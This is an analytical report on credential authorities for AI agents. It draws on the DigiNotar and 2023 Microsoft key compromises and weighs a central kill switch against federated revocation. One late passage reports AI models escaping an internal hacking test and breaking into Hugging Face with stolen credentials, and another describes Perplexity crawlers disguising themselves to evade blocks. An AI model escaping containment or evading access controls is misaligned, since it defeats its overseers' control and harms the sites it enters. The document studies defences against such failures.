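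DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) reported that most government sites had come close to a blackout. According to Computable, ministers later said there had been no serious disruption, only problems with the online services of a few municipalities. The two accounts are compatible, since the government had used the extra week to replace certificates. Some projects still suffered, including a new on-board computer for taxis, which was delayed by about six months.

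A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, before all its customers had moved. The government and electronic-signature certificates remained in force until 28 September. Even then, the land registry, notaries and bailiffs needed special arrangements to keep exchanging documents, as a minister told the Tweede Kamer (2011). Most of the remaining public certificates ended on 1 November. The tax service kept some of its own for longer, with extra security measures.

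### The Microsoft key, 2023

In May and June 2023, a group that investigators link to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read other people's email. The key signed tokens, which are credentials showing that a user has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, describes the attack in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

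Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. It should not have worked for organisations, but Microsoft published the keys for both systems in one place and had not properly updated the software that should have told consumer keys from organisations' keys. The key therefore gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. The group entered accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. It seems to have chosen its targets carefully, so it could have entered far more accounts than it did.

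The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. They contacted Microsoft on 16 June, about a month after the first known access. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to realise that someone was signing tokens with its key.

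Microsoft could then identify the victims more reliably than DigiNotar could. Microsoft no longer signed anything with the 2016 key, so every new token signed with it had to be a forgery. At DigiNotar, the same keys had signed both genuine and false certificates during the same weeks.

Microsoft never established how or when the group got the key, although it investigated 46 theories. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised that it had found no dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. Nobody knows whether the group took other keys.

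Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced its consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old. Stopping the replacements to avoid another outage made a compromise more damaging. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued them.

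Recovery was much easier than in DigiNotar's case because Microsoft ran both the authority and the email service that relied on it. Microsoft could disable the key, correct the faulty check and bring in new keys without waiting for anyone. An agent authority would be in DigiNotar's position because it could not change the software of 1,000 independent sites by itself.

### Six steps after a compromise

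Suppose an agent authority finds a credential in Larkspur's name that it has no record of approving. The two cases suggest this order of work:

1. **Stop issuing.** The authority should remove the smartcards and deactivate its keys, which works even if an intruder still controls the servers. DigiNotar found forgeries on 19 July, but its server produced another 124 the next morning. Deactivating the keys also stops new revocation lists, so the authority needs a separate key for those, on a separate machine.

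2. **Preserve evidence.** It should copy logs and disks before it restarts or repairs anything. DigiNotar's hardware security module erased its logs whenever someone switched it off, and they had gone by the time Fox-IT arrived. Fox-IT copied the disks of 265 systems, but it could not copy two others because the tax and customs service needed them running. An authority should therefore have spare machines that can take over essential work.

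3. **Establish the scope.** The authority should assume that an intruder could have used every key that was active on a machine within reach, unless independent records show otherwise. An outside firm's report in July identified two captured certificate servers at DigiNotar, when the intruder had taken all eight. A deadline helps here. If the authority cannot clear a key within, say, 24 hours, it should treat the key as compromised.

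4. **Distrust.** Sites stop accepting the affected keys. They also have to block any other route to them, such as the cross-signed certificates at DigiNotar.

5. **Move holders to another anchor.** Larkspur and other operators get credentials that sites can check without the compromised authority. Agents that do essential work should go first. If this step can start before sites withdraw their trust, fewer agents lose access.

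6. **Notify.** The authority tells operators and sites which credentials were false, when they worked and what to check. This full notice comes last because it depends on the scope, but a short warning should go to every site during the first step.

The final notice has to be easy to recognise. In 2023, some victims took Microsoft's messages for spam. Don Bacon, a member of the US Congress, thought an email telling him to change his password might be fraudulent. He learned from the FBI that someone had broken into his account. An agent authority could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a separate contact route with each operator.

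### Which safeguards would have helped at DigiNotar

The table applies safeguards to DigiNotar's dates. The verdicts are inferences and concern the interception in Iran, except where the table mentions Dutch services.

| Safeguard | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date web servers | Prevented this entry | The intruder used known security holes on 17 June |
| Certificate servers cut off from other networks | Prevented | The intruder could not have reached them remotely on 1 July |
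| Hardware security module | None | DigiNotar had one, and the intruder used it |
| Smartcards removed between uses | Delayed or prevented | The intruder would have had to wait for an employee to activate a key |
| Several independent approvals for each certificate | Prevented | Honest approvers would have found no request from Google |
| Authority limited to Dutch domain names | Prevented | Browsers that enforced the limit would have rejected a Google certificate |
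| Logs on a separate, secure server | Shortened or prevented | Staff could have found all the forgeries in July |
| Public warning on 19 July | Probably prevented | Browser makers would have had 16 days before the main attack |
| Compulsory transparency log | Probably prevented | Google would have had 25 days to notice a certificate in its name |
| Six-day certificates | Prevented | The last known forgery would have expired on 26 July |
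| Status service that rejects unknown serial numbers | Shortened at best | An attacker could have blocked the queries |
| Second anchor for certificate holders | None in Iran, but shorter disruption for Dutch services | Programs could have changed certificates without waiting weeks |

A public warning would have been the easiest of these measures. DigiNotar knew on 19 July that someone had forged certificates for well-known sites. On 28 July, a week before the main attack, it also found that someone in Iran had checked the status of one. Browser makers might have hesitated to reject the whole authority on that evidence, but they could have started asking which certificates were missing from its records.

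The six-day limit would have worked only if browsers had enforced it themselves, because an intruder who controls the issuing software could ignore any limit that exists only in the authority's settings. The intruder's certificate for Google was valid for two years.

The status service is a weaker defence than it appears from the 654,313 queries, because most browsers used soft-fail, meaning they accepted a certificate if the status check got no answer. The attacker let the queries through while the answer was "good", but could have blocked them once it became "revoked".

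The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends a stronger version, in which a provider records every token it issues and rejects any token missing from the record. This would have exposed the forged Microsoft tokens at their first use. But the board notes that it does not work for outside services that rely on a provider's logins. Sites that rely on an agent authority are also outside services, so for similar protection they would need to check a public log or query the authority.

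### A second anchor for agents

Browsers could reject DigiNotar because they already accepted many other authorities. A Dutch ministry could buy a replacement certificate from one of them, even if installing it took weeks. If agents had only one authority, Larkspur could not get a replacement elsewhere. Once the airline stopped trusting that authority, it would have no way to verify Larkspur's agent or anyone else's.

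The authority could create a new root key, but every site would have to get it by a route that did not depend on the old one. If the authority needed two days to create the key, and the 1,000 sites installed it at an even rate over the following week, the average site would be without verified agents for five and a half days. If the sites already had a second anchor, its operator could issue new credentials to all 10 million agents in about an hour, provided it had enough reserve capacity.

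Without a second authority, sites would be under strong pressure to keep accepting credentials that might be false. The Dutch government faced this pressure even though other authorities were available, and asked for an extra week. Agents are more like the automatic traffic that worried Donner than like people visiting a website, because many would stop when a site rejected their credentials.

After a break-in, sites can safely keep accepting credentials issued before it only if they can trust the issue dates. At DigiNotar they could not, because the intruder could have falsified the dates. An independent transparency log could supply reliable dates, but these would not help if credentials were short-lived. DigiNotar took 32 days to discover the intruder. If an agent authority took that long and its credentials lasted 24 hours, every credential issued before the break-in would have expired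 by the time it was discovered.

A standby key at the same authority helps if one key is stolen, but not if an intruder has taken over the authority's servers and altered its records. DigiNotar had standby certificate servers at another location, but Fox-IT found suspicious traffic suggesting the intruder may have reached that network too. The second anchor should therefore belong to a separate organisation with its own staff, servers and customer records.

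Sites should store this second anchor but not accept its credentials in normal times, because accepting credentials from both authorities would give a thief two targets. Each site could activate the anchor itself, or its software could do so after receiving signed notices from, say, three of five independent organisations. The first authority should not be able to activate the anchor or block its activation, because an intruder might control that authority.

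The second authority also has to know its customers before an emergency. If ten thousand operators applied on the same afternoon, an impostor could easily register as Larkspur in the rush. The first authority's records could not be relied on to check applicants, because an intruder might have changed them. Larkspur should register its domain and public key with both authorities from the start, and occasionally test that it can get a credential from the second.

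## Weighing a central switch against the risk it creates

A second authority makes a compromise easier to survive, but sites still have to decide how much power to give the first. The most disputed power is the central switch, which lets the first authority disable an agent at every relying site with one decision.

### The case for the switch

Suppose someone hijacks Larkspur's agent and uses it to buy tickets with stolen cards. If each of 1,000 travel sites loses €5,000 before noticing the fraud, the total loss is €5 million. If the agent visits the sites one after another and the authority blocks it everywhere after the tenth report, the loss is about €50,000.

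*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that agent identifiers make this kind of targeted action possible. An agent can split a harmful task among several sub-agents, and an identifier could link them all to the agent that created them. An identifier could also show that one agent is harming many sites when each site has seen only a small problem. The paper's proposals do not require a single authority, but a block works everywhere only if every site recognises the same identifiers.

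Identifiers also make responsibility clearer. *How to Count AIs* describes a fictional case in which a swarm of agents from several companies gets into a defence contractor's network while trying to improve someone's home internet connection. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the plan. A certificate tying each action to a human owner would let investigators identify that owner. Chan and colleagues add that the owner's name need not be public, since an intermediary could hold it and release it only for purposes such as legal action.

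A small hotel can't investigate every agent that wants to book a room, so it benefits from an authority that does this for it. Browsers help people similarly when they warn them about websites without encryption. But Chan and colleagues also describe the failure of TRUSTe, later called TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that sites with a TRUSTe certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A hotel that can't judge agents probably can't tell whether the authority is reliable either.

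In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US Intelligence Community, called for a "common identity system" that would give agents something like a digital birth certificate, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). Government networks are meant to give each user and device as little access as possible, but Cossa was concerned that agents need broad access from the start to work alone. The agencies had no unified system for identifying agents, and his office planned to start testing one in the autumn.

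A central switch can be very effective inside a network like this. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and the National Security Agency published guidance on AI agents with partner agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Under the guidance, TechInformed reported, operators should keep a trusted registry and refuse any agent or key missing from it. If every server follows this rule, removing an agent from the registry shuts it out completely. An airline can't apply the rule to its public website, because most of its human customers have no credentials either.

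### What the switch can reach

On the open web, an authority can block only agents whose credentials sites check. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, points out that some agents work inside the user's own browser, app or device session. An airline, for example, receives the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the traveller, and may be unable to tell that software is making the request. A valid login is evidence that someone controls the account, but does not prove that a person is using it.

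A central switch is least effective against the agents that people would most like to stop. A criminal can choose an agent without credentials, or run one on their own computer, where no commercial platform issues credentials for it. Honest operators have good reasons to register, so the authority can shut out nearly all honest agents by mistake but may be able to stop only some of the harmful ones. Those it can stop would mostly be honest operators' agents that have malfunctioned or been hijacked.

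Sites can encourage agents to identify themselves by offering them better service. Chan and colleagues suggest strict limits on how fast visitors can use the ordinary website and looser limits on a separate channel for agents. They warned in January 2025 that this incentive could weaken as agents became better at using websites made for people. A site could also switch off the agent channel during an incident without shutting out human visitors.

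Loosemore recommends limiting the action when a site can't identify the agent. The site can cap spending, ask the account holder to confirm an unusual request, send a receipt and provide a way to undo the result. If the airline requires fresh confirmation before selling one account more than €300 of tickets a day, it limits the damage from an agent in the traveller's browser without having to detect the agent. These measures also work when the authority is down. The main advantage of a central switch is that it can stop the agent from moving on to another site, which these measures can't do.

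There appears to be no documented case of an independent authority disabling a harmful agent across many unrelated sites. The nearest example is Cloudflare's action against the AI search company Perplexity in August 2025. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they blocked its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's test of the complaint in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare staff created new websites that no search engine had indexed, told all crawlers to stay away, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity gave detailed answers about their contents.

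Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity sent 20 to 25 million requests a day under its own name and another three to six million disguised as a Chrome browser. The disguised requests came from changing network addresses and reached tens of thousands of domains. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added a rule to detect the disguised traffic by its behaviour. PC Gamer reported that Perplexity criticised Cloudflare in response.

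Removing Perplexity from the list could not stop the disguised requests, because they did not use Perplexity's name. On Cloudflare's figures, these were about a tenth to a quarter of the total. The new rule could stop them, and Cloudflare offered it to all its customers, including non-paying ones. The case therefore supports central action, but Cloudflare could act because it saw the traffic to many websites, which an authority that only issued and revoked credentials would not have seen. Corral and colleagues also expected the crawler's behaviour to change as soon as they published their findings.

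OpenAI (2026) reported a more serious incident, which involved no verification authority. In July 2026, its models escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team and agents stopped them, and OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model involved. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, so revoking any credentials of their own would probably have made little difference.

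An operator can turn off some agents that an authority can't, including one in a traveller's browser if it depends on a model that the operator controls. Security companies are starting to sell similar controls. In November 2026 CrowdStrike introduced an "AI Kill Switch" to control access to AI models quickly. Its customers should ask whether the switch's commands go out in stages, since the company's 2024 outage began with an update that did not.

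### The case for federation

In a federation, several authorities follow common rules, but each vouches for its own operators and can disable only their agents. If five authorities each serve a fifth of the agents, a mistaken mass revocation at one leaves the other four fifths working. Sites can enforce this separation with name constraints. In the Agent Trust Infrastructure simulation, these stopped every attempt by an authority to vouch for someone else's organisation. An authority with fewer customers may also know them better, so it could phone Larkspur to ask whether a strange burst of bookings came from a hijacker or a sale.

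Designers of military networks face a similar choice. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US Special Operations Command, said networks should detect a compromise "in minutes and not months" and respond automatically, Breaking Defense reported. He also wanted separate compartments to contain the damage from one person's mistake. A central switch helps with rapid detection and response but makes that damage harder to contain.

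The main difficulty for a federation is getting a block to every site, since *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* found no reliable way to do this without a central provider. Five authorities that each notify 1,000 sites need 5,000 working connections instead of 1,000. Existing decentralised systems avoid the problem with credentials that expire quickly, which the paper describes as a poor fit for long-running agents. Automatic renewal by the agent's software weakens this objection, although a long enough outage at the authority would still interrupt the agent's work.

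The lack of a widely trusted issuer is at least as serious a problem for a central authority as for a federation. According to the same framework, nobody has the standing or the money to build a central authority. A federation could start with companies that already know their customers, but their identity systems may be incompatible, and no institution has clearly taken responsibility for connecting them.

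An operator that one authority expels might also register with another under a new name. Blocking a single agent would do little to stop an operator who runs many. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. To keep an expelled operator out, the authorities would need to tie each agent to a verified person or company and tell each other whom they had expelled.

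A federation also has no single member that can stop a failure spreading through services that many agents share. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* compares the missing mechanism for a joint halt to the circuit breakers that pause trading on stock markets. The organisations that run the shared services, such as registries, identity providers and marketplaces, have no forum for agreeing on a halt, and it is unclear what legal protection one of them would have if it interrupted everyone's business. They would need to resolve both problems before an emergency.

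### A break-even calculation

The following figures are invented. Suppose harmful agents cause four large incidents a year, each of which would cost €50 million if nobody intervened. The loss builds up evenly over ten hours. A central authority stops the agent after two hours, preventing 80% of the loss, while a federation takes four hours and prevents 60%.

yearly gain from the central switch = 4 × €50 million × (0.80 − 0.60) = €40 million

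Now suppose that a failure of the central authority costs €300 million, and a failure in the federation costs €60 million because it affects fewer agents. If both designs fail equally often:

extra cost of each central failure = €300 million − €60 million = €240 million

The central switch gains €40 million a year, so a single €240 million loss would cancel six years of gains. The switch is worthwhile only if failures happen less often than once every six years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

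| Assumption | Yearly gain from central switch | Extra cost per central failure | Central switch pays if failures are rarer than once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | €40 million | €240 million | 6 years |
| One incident a year | €10 million | €240 million | 24 years |
| Twelve incidents a year | €120 million | €240 million | 2 years |
| Federation averts 75% | €10 million | €240 million | 24 years |
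| Only half the loss comes from agents with credentials | €20 million | €240 million | 12 years |
| Central failure costs €1 billion | €40 million | €940 million | 23.5 years |
| Central failure costs €100 million | €40 million | €40 million | 1 year |

Changing several assumptions at once shifts the break-even point much more. It is 376 years with one incident a year, a federation that averts 75% and a central failure that costs €1 billion. It falls to four months with twelve incidents a year, a federation that averts 60% and a central failure that costs €100 million.

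Nobody has measured any of these inputs for agents. The easiest to measure is probably the difference in speed between the two designs. Authorities could run a joint exercise, blocking a harmless test agent and recording when each site starts to refuse it. They should time how long people take to notice the problem and decide what to do, as well as how long the message takes to arrive. If most of the delay comes before the decision, a central switch may save much less than two hours.

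The frequency of failures is much harder to establish. Ten years without a failure would still be weak evidence that an authority fails less than once every six years. An authority that failed at random once every six years on average would have a 19% chance of a clean record over ten years. That chance would fall to 5% over about 18 years.

Using one figure for every kind of failure is also misleading. Suppose a central authority has one outage a year that costs €20 million, and one key theft every 50 years, on average, that costs €2 billion. Outages then cost an average of €20 million a year and thefts €40 million. If each failure costs a fifth as much in a federation, the central design's extra cost is €48 million a year, which is more than the €40 million it gains. But there is a 67% chance that no theft will happen in the first 20 years. In that case, the extra cost over those years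 would be only €16 million a year, and the central switch would look like a clear success.

Assuming that both designs fail equally often favours the federation. If the federation has five authorities and each fails as often as the central one would, it has five failures costing €60 million each for every central failure costing €300 million. The average cost of failures is then the same for both designs, and the central switch is €40 million a year better however often failures occur.

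The case for federation then depends on one large failure doing more harm than five small ones. It probably would if travellers had no other authority's agents to turn to. If a central failure cost €600 million for this reason, the break-even point would be seven and a half years. The case would also be stronger if the federation's members failed less often than a central authority, perhaps because they were simpler or less attractive to attackers.

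### Designs between the two

Authorities can share part of the switch without merging. They could issue and check credentials separately but publish their blocks in one revocation feed that every site reads. This small central provider would solve much of the federation's revocation problem. If it cut the delay from four hours to two and a half, the federation would prevent 75% of the loss in the example instead of 60%.

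Sites should let the feed block agents but never approve them. Someone who took over the feed could then shut out honest agents or hold back new blocks, but could not admit an impostor with no credential. If the feed went down, sites would keep their last copy and miss only new blocks. The servers behind a site's receiver would also need to confirm receipt of each revocation, since it can reach the receiver without reaching them.

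The authorities could go further and let each member block only the agents it had vouched for. A thief with one member's key could then block only a fifth of the agents. But the other four members could not stop a harmful agent if the member that had vouched for it was slow, offline or unwilling to act.

A **quorum for global blocks** would let the authorities act together. Suppose three of the five must agree, and each independently takes between zero and 60 minutes to respond, with every time equally likely. On average, the first response comes after ten minutes, the third after 30 and the fifth after 50. Waiting for the third response rather than acting on the first therefore adds 20 minutes. In the example, where a harmful agent causes €5 million of damage an hour, this delay would cost about €1.7 million per incident, or €6.7 million a year.

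In return, one careless employee or one stolen key would no longer be enough to block an agent everywhere. The protection is weaker if all five authorities rely on the same evidence. A competitor of Larkspur could send each of them the same forged complaints, and three might honestly vote to block its agent. To guard against this, at least some of the authorities would need to check with Larkspur or look at the sites' own records before voting.

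**Blocks that expire** limit the damage from a mistake that nobody corrects, but a harmful agent may return if the authority can't renew its block. If a block lasts 24 hours and the authority renews it every 12, the block will survive any outage of up to 12 hours. An attacker who could keep the authority offline for longer might get the agent readmitted. Longer blocks make this attack harder but prolong mistakes. A person should review the evidence before each renewal, because automatic renewal would extend mistaken blocks too. These measures don't stop someone who has stolen the authority's key from renewing a false block.

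**Local override** lets a site keep admitting an agent that the authority has blocked. Suppose 5% of sites override a correct block. If the damage is spread evenly across sites, a central switch would avert 76% of the loss instead of 80%, and its advantage over the federation would fall from €40 million to €32 million a year. But if overrides also halved the cost of a central failure to €150 million, the break-even point would fall from six years to less than three.

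That saving is realistic only for mistaken blocks and some outages, because overriding a block does not stop forged credentials. Criminals could also exploit overrides, for example by phoning the small hotel, pretending to work for Larkspur and asking the receptionist to readmit the agent. An override should therefore cover one agent, expire within a day and allow only low-risk actions. Sites should report their overrides to the authority. If 200 sites override the same block within an hour, the block is probably a mistake, and the authority should review it immediately.

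The four designs can work together:

1. The authority that vouched for an agent can block it through the shared feed for one hour by itself.
2. Three of the five authorities can extend the block to 24 hours. They can also impose one if the agent's own authority does not act.
3. The block lapses unless three authorities renew it.
4. Any site can override a block for low-risk actions, and can refuse any agent whether or not the authorities have blocked it.

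The first rule keeps most of a central switch's speed when the agent's own authority is working, and limits what that authority can do alone. The other three rules make blocks slower or less complete.

Suppose this combination stops an agent after three hours on average, averting 70% of the loss, and that a failure costs €100 million. If all three designs fail equally often, the combination saves the most over a fairly wide range of failure rates, from once in two years to once in ten. The federation does better if failures are more frequent than that, and the full central switch does better if they are rarer. At one failure in six years, the combination saves about €123 million a year after the cost of failures, compared with €110 million for each of the other two. This advantage is modest and depends on invented figures.

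Requiring three authorities to agree before blocking an agent does much less to protect against forgery. A thief with an authority's signing key can create new agents faster than the three can agree to block them, so sites would still need to reject the stolen key and have a second trust anchor ready.
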